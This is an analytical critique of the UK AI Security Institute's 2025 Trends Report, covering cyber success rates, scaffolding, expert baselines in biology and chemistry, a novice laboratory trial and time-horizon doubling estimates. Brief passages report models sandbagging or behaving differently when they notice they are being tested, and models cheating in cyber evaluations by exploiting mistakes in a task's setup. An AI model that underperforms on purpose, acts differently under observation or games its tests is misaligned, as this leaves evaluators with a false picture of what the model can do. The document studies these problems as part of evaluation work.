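It is somewhat unclear which tasks AISI used for the comparison. According to the main text, the score improved on the cyber "development set", but the chart's caption refers to AISI's cyber task set and says that staff developed the new scaffold on a "separate development task set". If AISI measured the gain on the tasks it had used to tune the scaffold, the gain would probably be smaller on new tasks.

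AISI claims in its heading for this result that better scaffolding "consistently improves performance", but the experiment covers only one model. The claim has some support from programming. On SWE-bench, a public set of problems, AISI found that agents with the best outside scaffolds reliably beat the best models with a basic one. The gap was largest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and has since narrowed. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had begun to matter less, the problems had become too easy, or developers hadn't yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

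A gain of nearly 10 points is about a quarter of the rise at apprentice level from 2023 to 2025, although the two figures may come from different mixes of tasks. Differences in elicitation effort between models could therefore account for a noticeable part of the trend, but AISI doesn't report how much effort it put into each one.

### The nine-flag range

AISI also tested models in its nine-flag cyber range, but published results for only the first three flags. It graded the first flag as suitable for a technical non-expert, and the second and third as apprentice-level. Models increasingly succeeded on the first, but their success rates on the other two remained low.

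The best models in the report solved apprentice-level tasks half of the time, yet models in general did poorly on two flags that AISI had placed at the same level. This may be partly because the range results include weaker models as well as the best ones. A network is probably also harder to work in than a self-contained puzzle, even when a person would need the same experience for both. Two flags are too few to be conclusive, but they are a reason not to treat "apprentice-level" as a description of what a model could do in a real attack.

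The range results may also overstate the models' ability. AISI notes that the chart shows performance on each flag in isolation. A real attacker has to get through every stage in turn. To use invented figures, a model with an 80% chance of capturing the first flag and a 20% chance of capturing each of the next two would have about a 3% chance of capturing all three in sequence, assuming that success at one stage didn't affect the next. Six more flags would follow, and AISI did not report how any model did on them.

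These results were soon out of date. AISI built other ranges in 2026, and newer models completed some of them from start to finish.

### What AISI put in the executive summary

The executive summary has three cyber results: the rise to 50% at apprentice level, the first success on an expert-level task, and a doubling time of about eight months for the length of task that models can complete. AISI left the scaffold experiment and the range out of both the summary and its blog post on five key findings.

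Leaving out the range makes the models seem more capable of real attacks than the evidence showed. The scaffold experiment suggests that the test scores are too low, so omitting it makes the models seem less capable. Since these effects run in opposite directions, the omissions don't point to a simple wish to alarm or reassure. But they leave busy readers without the two results that would help them judge how far to trust the others.

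The summary also drops some of the main text's qualifications. In the main text, AISI refers to a model completing "any" expert-level tasks, and a label on the PDF's chart refers to a single task. The summary describes the model as the first that could "successfully complete expert-level tasks". The list of milestones goes further, stating that models started completing apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and expert-level tasks in 2025. Both statements are true only in the sense that models sometimes succeeded. In late 2023, they failed at apprentice-level tasks more than nine times out of ten.

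The summary presents the main result more cautiously than the main text does. It compares the 50% with a score of just over 10% in early 2024, while the main text and the blog post compare it with 9% or less in late 2023.

In its factsheet, the UK government presented the Trends Report as a "clear, authoritative picture" of what frontier systems can and cannot do. AISI is more careful in its appendix, where it acknowledges the gap between controlled tests and practice.

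### What AISI withheld

AISI left the models unnamed because it wanted to show broad trends, not to rank models or developers. Some companies may also be more willing to give AISI access if a poor result stays anonymous. AISI does name models in other publications, such as its late 2024 evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Because this report doesn't, readers can't tell whether the line reflects one company's progress or the whole industry's.

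The case for keeping the tasks secret is stronger, since a detailed description of a task on developing malware could help someone develop it. Secrecy also makes the tasks less likely to end up in training data and raise later scores. But AISI could have published the number of tasks, the success rate for each and the token limits without creating either risk.

AISI tested updated versions of some pre-2025 models but plotted their scores at the models' original release dates. Suppose a company released a model in March 2024 that would have scored 12%, and AISI tested an October update that scored 20%. The chart would show 20% in March. This makes early scores too high and the rise after them too small, and AISI acknowledges that it may therefore be underestimating the pace of improvement. Some milestones, such as passing 20% at apprentice level, may also have happened later than the chart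 suggests.

Refusals could also lower the scores, because a model with strong safeguards may refuse a hacking task and an automatic marker would count that as a failure. AISI does not report which cyber scores came from versions whose safeguards differed from those of the public product. If developers strengthened their safeguards over time and AISI tested the protected versions, the trend line would understate how much the models' underlying skill had grown.

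A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of past test runs for signs of sandbagging. It found no model that reasoned openly about performing badly, although in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. AISI notes that models might sandbag in ways its monitor can't detect. The search makes sandbagging an unlikely explanation for the low scores of 2023, but it is weaker evidence about more capable models.

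AISI says that readers should not treat the Trends Report as a forecast. In the accompanying blog post, it adds that the trends are "not guaranteed to continue" but that people must take seriously the possibility that they will. These positions are compatible, since a government can prepare for an outcome without predicting it. Still, readers may be tempted to extend a rising line, and AISI gives no range of possible futures to show how uncertain that would be.

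### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can check the report's reasoning but not its data. The error formula is public, so anyone can work out what it implies. AISI has also released Inspect Cyber, an open-source version of its framework for building and running cyber tests. A university team could use it to write its own tasks at the four levels and check for a similar rise. Close agreement would be good evidence that AISI's result does not depend on its particular tasks. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because the team could not compare its tasks with AISI's.

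Nobody outside AISI can confirm that it graded the tasks correctly, that the published subset is representative, or that the suite stayed the same from 2023 to 2025. The size of the trend depends on these points. Its direction is much more certain, because scores rose on all four levels, the gain at apprentice level is far larger than luck could plausibly explain, and tests by other organisations also found rapid improvement over the same period.

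In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In a capture-the-flag task, a model might find the hidden text through a mistake in the test's setup rather than by exploiting the intended flaw, and an automatic marker would still record a success. The Trends Report does not discuss cheating in its cyber tests, so readers can't tell whether AISI looked for such successes or removed them from the 2025 scores.

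### No second edition by December 2026

AISI wrote in December 2025 that it aimed to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, but it does not appear to have published a second by 2 December 2026. Its list of posts did not include one in late November, and its website banner still linked to the first edition on 1 December.

AISI has instead published separate results, usually naming the model and often within weeks of its release. These include evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* revised the eight-month doubling time in May 2026. In July, AISI compared open-weight models with the frontier and still sorted its narrow cyber tasks into the Trends Report's four difficulty levels, though it no longer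 uses the pooled chart.

These publications answer some of the criticisms of the Trends Report. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, names all three models tested and states that the testers disabled their cyber safeguards. Readers therefore know which models the results describe and that the public versions might behave differently.

The drawback is that a reader who wants to extend the 2025 chart has to gather the scores from separate posts. The tests may have had different limits on computing power, and scores from tests with high and low limits do not belong on the same line. A second edition could have avoided this problem by retesting older models under the new conditions.

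AISI's directors also wrote publicly to the government at the end of November, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnikell had contributed to the Trends Report. The directors warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The passages the newspaper quoted are judgements about where AI is heading and include no test scores.

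## How AISI's 2025 Trends Report scored models against biologists and chemists

Most of the biology and chemistry charts in the AI Security Institute's (AISI) Trends Report show how far models score below or above experts with PhDs, while the main cyber chart shows success rates. By 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts on general biology questions and almost 90% higher on questions about fixing failed experiments. AISI published much less evidence on whether models help people do laboratory work.

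### Why the charts use an expert baseline

AISI doesn't explain why it presents the two domains differently, but the reason may be how the tasks are scored. A model either completes a cyber task or doesn't, so a success rate of 50% is easy to understand. An answer to a biology question may run to several paragraphs and be partly right, so a score of 61% is hard to interpret without knowing that specialists scored 38% on the questions, which AISI deliberately made hard.

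Comparing models with people also makes grading errors less serious. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, which describes AISI's method as of 2024, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen argue that an imperfect grader still allows a fair comparison if it treats people and models alike. For example, a grader that cuts everyone's marks by a tenth leaves the ratio between the scores unchanged. But if it gave models five percentage points too many and graded experts correctly, a model with a true score of 56% would get 61%, and its lead over experts who scored 38% would appear to be 60% instead of 47%.

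### The questions, the experts and the grader

AISI used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen prefer open-ended questions because they resemble real conversations with a chatbot, and because models can often get multiple-choice questions right by ruling out wrong answers.

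Answers are typically 100 to 400 words long. A language model marks them using written guidance on what makes an answer to each question correct, partially correct or incorrect. When AISI tested a much stronger model or one from an unfamiliar family, it typically had experts mark 50 of the model's answers per question set and compared their marks with the grading model's. Agreement was usually between 0.75 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found no sign that grading models favoured their own answers. These checks date from 2024, and AISI gives no agreement figures for newer models in the Trends Report.

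The experts had PhDs in relevant subjects or what AISI considered equivalent experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. A policy specialist might know a lot about dangerous pathogens but little about why a cell culture has died. AISI doesn't say how many experts there were, how long they had or whether they could search the web. In an earlier round of tests, experts had web access and up to an hour, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*, but the conditions may have changed.

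Motivation also affects the human baseline. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that when they paid people a base rate per answer and a bonus for correct ones, some typed a short wrong answer to any question that looked too hard and moved on. That would lower the human score and make the models look better. AISI knew about the problem and tried to design its study to avoid it, but readers can't tell how well it succeeded.

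The average can also hide what specialists know. Suppose three biologists can each answer a different third of the questions. Each would score 33%, though together they could answer everything. A model that scored 61% would beat each of them but lose to the team. If AISI's experts answered questions outside their own fields, its result shows that a model has broader knowledge than a typical specialist, but not that it knows more about viruses than a virologist does.

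### What the relative scores mean in absolute terms

To convert a relative score, multiply the experts' score by one plus the model's lead. In biology, 38% × 1.6 is about 61%.

| Test | Expert score | Best models compared with experts | Best models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, 2022 | 38% | 40% lower | About 23% |
| Biology questions, 2025 | 38% | 60% higher | About 61% |
| Chemistry questions, 2025 | 48% | Higher; no figure in the text | Above 48% |
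| Biology troubleshooting, 2025 | 44% | Almost 90% higher | About 83% |

AISI's executive summary states that models exceed the expert baseline on open-ended questions "by up to 60%". This figure is relative to the experts' score of 38%, which the chart in the PDF sets at 1.0. A lay reader could easily add 60 percentage points to the 38% instead and conclude that models get almost everything right. The main text describes the 2025 result as "+0.6 relative", which could be misread in the same way.

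The summary describes models as "up to 90% better than human experts" at providing troubleshooting support for laboratory experiments. AISI compared the marks that models and experts received for written answers to questions about common laboratory problems. The figure does not mean that models scored almost perfectly, or that a scientist with a failed experiment would be almost twice as likely to fix it with a model's help as with an expert's.

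In the main text, AISI writes more precisely that models' *scores* are almost 90% higher. But it puts "absolute score 44%" in brackets straight after the claim about models, so a hasty reader could mistake the experts' score for the models'. AISI could have avoided both problems by writing that the best models scored about 83% and experts 44%. Those figures would still show a large gap, and also that the models lost about a sixth of the marks.

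Relative scores also make it hard to compare subjects. A model that scored 61% in both subjects would be 60% above the experts in biology but only 27% above them in chemistry, because the chemists did better on their questions. A perfect score would be 163% above the experts in biology and 108% above them in chemistry. The higher line for biology therefore doesn't show that models are better at biology than at chemistry.

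The expert baseline is also uncertain. AISI reports it as a single number, but another group of experts might have scored 42% on the biology questions. The same model would then be 45% above them instead of 60%.

AISI lists open-ended questions and troubleshooting as separate achievements, but the troubleshooting questions are part of the two main question sets, so the two results are not independent evidence that models outperform experts. In biology, the best models scored about 83% on the troubleshooting questions and 61% on the whole set, so they presumably did worse on the other questions.

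A separate test used photographs like those a novice might take, such as a dish of bacteria or the reading on an instrument. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on its three tasks. In the second quarter of 2025, a model beat the experts for the first time, on two of the tasks.

### Writing a laboratory protocol

AISI also asks models to write protocols, because short questions don't show whether a model can plan a whole experiment. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink developed this method in *Long-Form Tasks* to measure how helpful models are as scientific assistants. The Trends Report covers three such tasks, in bacteriology, virology and chemistry. A judge made up of two models scores each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024.

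The AI Security Institute had some of these protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scoring. This is stronger evidence than an automatic judge's scores alone, but AISI doesn't say how many protocols it tested or how many worked.

The executive summary gives models' scores on the same three tasks relative to experts instead of on the 10-point scale. AISI doesn't give the experts' scores in the text, so readers can't convert these figures to absolute scores, though they can for the question sets. A model can beat the experts without producing a usable protocol. If experts averaged 3 points (an invented figure), a model with 4 would beat them and still leave out something essential.

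In AISI's human uplift study on recovering a virus, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet. This means they were about 4.7 times as likely to succeed only if success is rare.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, their odds would be 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175 for people with a model. Dividing those odds by one plus themselves converts them to a probability of 1.175 / 2.175, or about 54%, so people with a model would be 2.7 times as likely to succeed. AISI doesn't give the internet group's success rate, so the rates below are only examples.

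| Success with internet only | Success with a model, at 4.7 times the odds | Range from the confidence interval | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 5–14% | 4.4 |
| 20% | 54% | 41–66% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 74–89% | 1.6 |

The whole interval is well above 1, so the models clearly helped. But a rise from 2% to 9% would be much less worrying than a rise from 20% to 54%, and AISI's figure is compatible with both. The task also suits a language model unusually well, because a participant could have asked the model to write the whole protocol and submitted the result. The study may therefore have largely measured the model's own ability. Carrying out a protocol requires skills that a model can't supply this way.

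### Designing a plasmid

AISI also tested whether models with web search and other tools could help design plasmids, which are circular pieces of DNA that researchers use in genetic engineering. The best models reached 100% on an easy version, where AISI told them which entries to fetch from an online database. They also improved on a harder version, where they had to work out what to look for.

Models still struggled to complete a design from start to finish. They sometimes found the right pieces and then put them together in the wrong order. Even so, AISI suggests that AI assistance might cut the work from weeks to days, though it gives no measurements of the time saved. The saving is plausible for an expert who can spot and correct the mistakes, but much less so for a novice. The executive summary leaves out the plasmid test, one of the clearest failures in this part of the report.

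### Whether novices succeed in a real laboratory

The AI Security Institute claims that models' skill at troubleshooting translates into "meaningful real-world assistance". It bases this on internal studies in which novices with a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI doesn't report the tasks, the number of participants, their success rate, or whether a comparison group worked without a model.

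A much more detailed study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), appeared two months later. It describes a randomised trial with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, so this is probably the study whose results were still pending in the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

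The researchers gave 77 participants access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the tasks, and they had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a participant belonged to.

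The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without them (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference.

So few people succeeded that the trial could not measure the effect precisely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that there was probably no large effect. This is reasonable if "large" means a tripling, but the trial could easily have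 missed a doubling.

Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but passed it when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly every session. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four of the tasks.

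Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Unlike AISI's 4.7, this figure compares probabilities, so a success rate of 20% would rise to about 28%. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

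AISI's claim that novices with a model *can succeed* at hard laboratory tasks could still be true. In the trial, 53 of the 77 people with models succeeded at growing cells, but so did 42 of the 76 without them, and AISI published no comparable figure for its own studies. Its tasks may also have been shorter or easier. Hong and colleagues cite the Trends Report among laboratory studies that they describe as rare, limited to ten or fewer people, or short.

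The two studies also differ on whether heavier model use is linked to greater success. In the trial, heavier use did not clearly predict success at growing cells, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a link. The link AISI found may not be causal, because determined novices may both ask more questions and work harder, and people who get further have more to ask about.

The high test scores are also compatible with the trial's results. An expert's question contains the right technical terms, while a novice may not notice the detail that explains why the cells are dying and is less able to recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, models often recommended the wrong sequences or supplies, which fits the failures AISI saw in plasmid design. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to handle the equipment. Two in five people with models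 never uploaded a photograph, so they did not get the kind of help that AISI's image test measures.

The trial did not measure the greatest danger that mid-2025 models could pose. Someone with laboratory experience might get more out of a model than these participants, most of whom were undergraduates with four hours of training in using AI. But the researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials and complete the whole process.

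### Results for newer models

AISI wrote in the Trends Report that it aimed to release more of its laboratory results, but it does not appear to have done so by the end of June 2026. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 people that AISI commissioned, but it tested hacking skills.

No randomised laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026 seems to have appeared either, so the best available estimate of how much AI helps novices in a biology laboratory still comes from the summer of 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then. Hong and colleagues published their analysis code and plans, so another team could repeat the trial with newer models, but it would need far more participants. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, the trial would need roughly 430 people in each group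 to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

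## AISI's estimates of how fast cyber task length doubles

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures progress in cyber by how quickly the length of tasks that models can complete doubles. In late 2025 it estimated a doubling time of about eight months. In May 2026 it published a new estimate of 4.7 months and reported that two recent models had improved faster still. The two estimates cover different periods, so at least part of the change comes from the choice of start date.

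### Calculating a time horizon

AISI took the method from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it using 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. The method has four steps:

1. Testers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person. METR timed professionals on most of its tasks and averaged the successful attempts.
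2. A model attempts each task several times (about eight in METR's study).
3. For each model, testers fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes a chosen success rate, such as 50%.
4. Testers plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

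The curve in the third step is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

With natural logarithms, this simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit estimates h and β for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

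The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers. Setting p to 0.8 gives (t / h)^β = 1/4, so

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. If β were 2, the success rate would fall more steeply around 60 minutes, and the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8 to 1.

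The line in the fourth step is

log₂(horizon) = a + b × release date

If the date is in months, b is the number of doublings per month and the doubling time is 1/b. With a doubling time of T months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(n/T) in n months.

With a β of 0.86, in the middle of METR's range, doubling a model's horizon raises its chance of success on a task at the old 50% horizon from 50% to about 64%, so the model isn't twice as good. The executive summary of AISI's Trends Report is misleading where it states that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months", because the length of task doubled, not the success rate.

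A horizon of one hour refers to tasks that take a person an hour, which a model might finish in five minutes. Readers can easily mistake the horizon for the time a model can work on its own. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), corrected this misreading and warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

### From eight months to 4.7

AISI made its first estimate in November 2025. A month later, its Trends Report described the doubling time as "roughly eight months, as an estimated upper bound", meaning that progress was at least this fast. The executive summary leaves out the words "upper bound". AISI doesn't explain why the figure is an upper bound, but one likely reason is that it plotted updated versions of some older models at their original release dates, which makes early models look too capable and progress look too slow.

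The text of the Trends Report gives only rough endpoints for this trend, from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. That is at least a sixfold rise, or 2.6 doublings, in about 28 months, so the endpoints show only that the doubling time was at most about 11 months. A doubling time of eight months would require an elevenfold rise, for example from 6 minutes to 68. That is consistent with the endpoints, but the eight-month figure depends on the data in AISI's chart.

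In February 2026 AISI calculated a new figure of 4.7 months, covering the period since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. It published this in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The chart in the Trends Report uses a 50% success rate and the May post uses 80%. The AI Security Institute states in the May post that the November figure was eight months at both rates, so the change in success rate doesn't explain the shorter doubling time.

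The choice of success rate does affect the horizons themselves. In May AISI expected Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, to succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If METR's ratio also holds for AISI's tasks, the model's 50% horizon would be between 64 and 96 minutes, which is consistent with the "over an hour" in the Trends Report.

The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 a year if it doubles every eight months, and by 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. After two years the factors are 8 and 34, so a 16-minute horizon would reach about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one.

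### The start date

AISI calls the 4.7 months an acceleration from its November estimate, but the trend in the Trends Report begins in early 2023, while the trend behind the 4.7-month estimate begins in late 2024. Suppose the horizon doubled every 12 months during 2023 and 2024 and every 4.7 months during 2025 (invented figures). The same data would then give an average doubling time of 7.9 months if measured from the start of 2023 and 4.7 months if measured from the end of 2024.

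Other studies also found shorter doubling times for more recent models. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days (6.8 months) for models from 2019 to early 2025, but 143 days (4.7 months) for models from 2024 alone.

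The three studies share a method and test many of the same models, so they are not fully independent. But they used different tasks, and all of them found faster growth in the later period, which makes it likely that progress sped up around 2024. The size of the change is much less certain, because a short period contains few models. METR's researchers had low confidence in their trend for 2024 and early 2025 because it rested on only seven frontier models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that the trend in METR's data is visible over several years, but that over shorter periods noise hides differences between models that are obviously unequal.

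AISI tested how much its estimate depends on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model produced the result. At those two rates, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 7.6 or 5.3 a year. However, the range doesn't include uncertainty about the tasks, how long they take humans, the computing limit or the start date.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

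By the time AISI published its new estimate, two models had substantially exceeded both the eight-month and 4.7-month trends. AISI tested the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, between February and May 2026. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The post's text doesn't give the two models' horizons. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes in September 2025. From that starting point, an eight-month doubling time would have led AISI to expect a horizon of about 29 minutes by April 2026, and a 4.7-month doubling time would have led it to expect about 45 minutes. In a later post, AISI put the horizon at the frontier at roughly two hours, under the same limit on computing.

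Even the two-hour estimate may be too low. AISI's suite had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time when AISI removed the computing limit. A model with a perfect record on tasks of at least eight hours would seem to have an 80% horizon far above two hours. AISI doesn't explain the difference. The estimate may come from the fitted trend rather than the best model, or failures on shorter tasks may have pulled it down.

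The method works poorly for models this strong because it has to find the task length at which success drops to 80%. If success doesn't drop that far within the suite, the estimate depends on an assumption about longer tasks. AISI acknowledges this, and its chart shows large upper error bars for both models. AISI also notes that it has only a few human times for the six longest tasks.

With only six long tasks, the estimate also depends heavily on which ones AISI happened to include. Kwa and colleagues argue that the choice of tasks affects all models in a similar way, so a trend is more reliable than any one horizon. That argument is less reassuring for the longest tasks than for those in the middle of a suite, because the longest tasks mainly affect the estimates for the newest models, at the end of the trend line.

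METR has the same problem, even with more tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong critique, notes that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the horizons of 2025's leading models fell. It adds that horizons may contain little information beyond the share of tasks a model solves. If so, a horizon's meaning depends largely on the human completion time assigned to each task.

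### The token limit

AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which it describes as relatively low, to keep results comparable over time. Without this limit, success rates in May were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons.

A fixed token limit affects long tasks more than short ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026, reports that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for one that takes an hour. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore hardly matters for a five-minute task but can stop a model partway through a long one. Models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. AISI had already warned in March, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, that testers need high token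 limits to see what recent models can do.

The token limit also changes the trend, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. One recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. At the frontier, the horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

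AISI gives no doubling time for the higher token limit. If the 4.7-month trend became 60% steeper, the doubling time would be 2.9 months and the horizon would grow about 17-fold a year instead of sixfold. This is only an illustration, since the 60% refers to a more recent group of models, but it shows that the token limit can matter as much as the difference between AISI's first two estimates.

The 14-hour figure is also uncertain. It is longer than the longest task in the suite as AISI described it in May, so unless AISI had added longer tasks, it had to extrapolate beyond its data. AISI used a penalised fit, which prevents extreme estimates when a model almost never fails. With so few failures, the choice of penalty can affect the result.

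AISI concludes that the doubling rate is partly a consequence of the token budget, "not a fixed property of frontier cyber progress". The lower limit shows how much more a model can do with a fixed number of tokens, which matters for an attacker with little money. The higher limit is closer to what a well-funded group could achieve.

### Human times

AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its cyber suite and used experts' estimates for the rest. The earlier chart in the Trends Report used only estimates. AISI argues that timing people gives a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives, but other experts could be faster or slower.

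Some errors in AISI's estimates of how long tasks take experts would leave the doubling time unchanged. If every task really took twice as long as AISI thought, every model's horizon would double and the slope of the line would stay the same. Choosing fast or slow experts can therefore change the horizon a lot with very little effect on the trend. In METR's study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in a piece of software.

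Errors in experts' estimates of task length do change the trend if they differ between short and long tasks. Suppose models progressed from 10-minute tasks to 80-minute tasks in two years, which is three doublings, or one every eight months. If experts wrongly estimated that the short tasks took 5 minutes but were right about the long ones, the rise would look like four doublings, or one every six months.

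Kwa and colleagues saw this kind of effect in SWE-bench Verified, where human task times are estimated. The doubling time was about 70 days, about half the 143 days on their own tasks. They concluded that the estimators had underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which made weaker models look worse and progress look faster. AISI's experts may have made the same mistake or the opposite one.

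Petrov and Volkov estimated the horizon independently of AISI, using the results of human contestants in the March 2025 Cyber Apocalypse hacking contest instead of experts' guesses. They found that AI agents had a 50% horizon of about an hour of work by a typical contestant. This is close to AISI's figure of over an hour for mid-2025, but data from one contest isn't enough to confirm a rate of growth.

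### METR's series and its correction

In its May post, AISI compared its result with METR's data on software tasks. From METR's results for frontier models since OpenAI's o1-preview, AISI calculated an 80% doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. The two organisations tested slightly different models. The agreement makes it less likely that AISI's fast trend is specific to its own tasks, but it doesn't rule out an error in the method they share.

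METR's figures have changed too. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes METR's move to a larger task suite in January 2026. The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and those that take at least eight hours increased from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the margin of error fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, but METR still considered its margins very wide. It also found that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, keeps the old and new series separate, and a trend line that combined them would be misleading.

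In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a kind of penalty that AISI later used in its own fit. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling. If it affected only the last model in a 15-month trend, it would lengthen a doubling time of 4.2 months to 4.6. In a six-year trend, it would lengthen a doubling time of 7 months to only 7.2. Modelling choices therefore change the estimated doubling time more when the trend covers a short period, as AISI's does. AISI made its comparison after METR's correction, so its 4.2 months presumably already includes it.

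The 80% horizon is especially sensitive to such choices because it depends on β as well as h. Suppose the 50% horizon doubled every 5.5 months for 15 months while β rose from 0.8 to 1.2. The 80% horizon would then double every 4.2 months for the same models and tasks. In METR's original data, the two doubling times were nearly the same, at 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 for the 50% horizon. But a commenter on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical critique on LessWrong, thinks that estimates of 80% horizons already depend heavily on researchers' modeling assumptions.

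The table converts the estimates to the same units.

| Data | Success rate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, estimate of November 2025 | 50% and 80% | From early 2023 in the Trends Report | About 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber, estimate of February 2026 | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
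| Lyptus Research, cyber | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software, original study | 50% | 2019 to early 2025 | 6.8 months | 3.4 times |
| METR, software, calculated by AISI | 80% | Since late 2024, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

All the doubling-time estimates since 2024 are between four and six months. For the period before Mythos Preview, that range is better supported than the exact figure of 4.7 months.

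### Why AISI publishes the estimate

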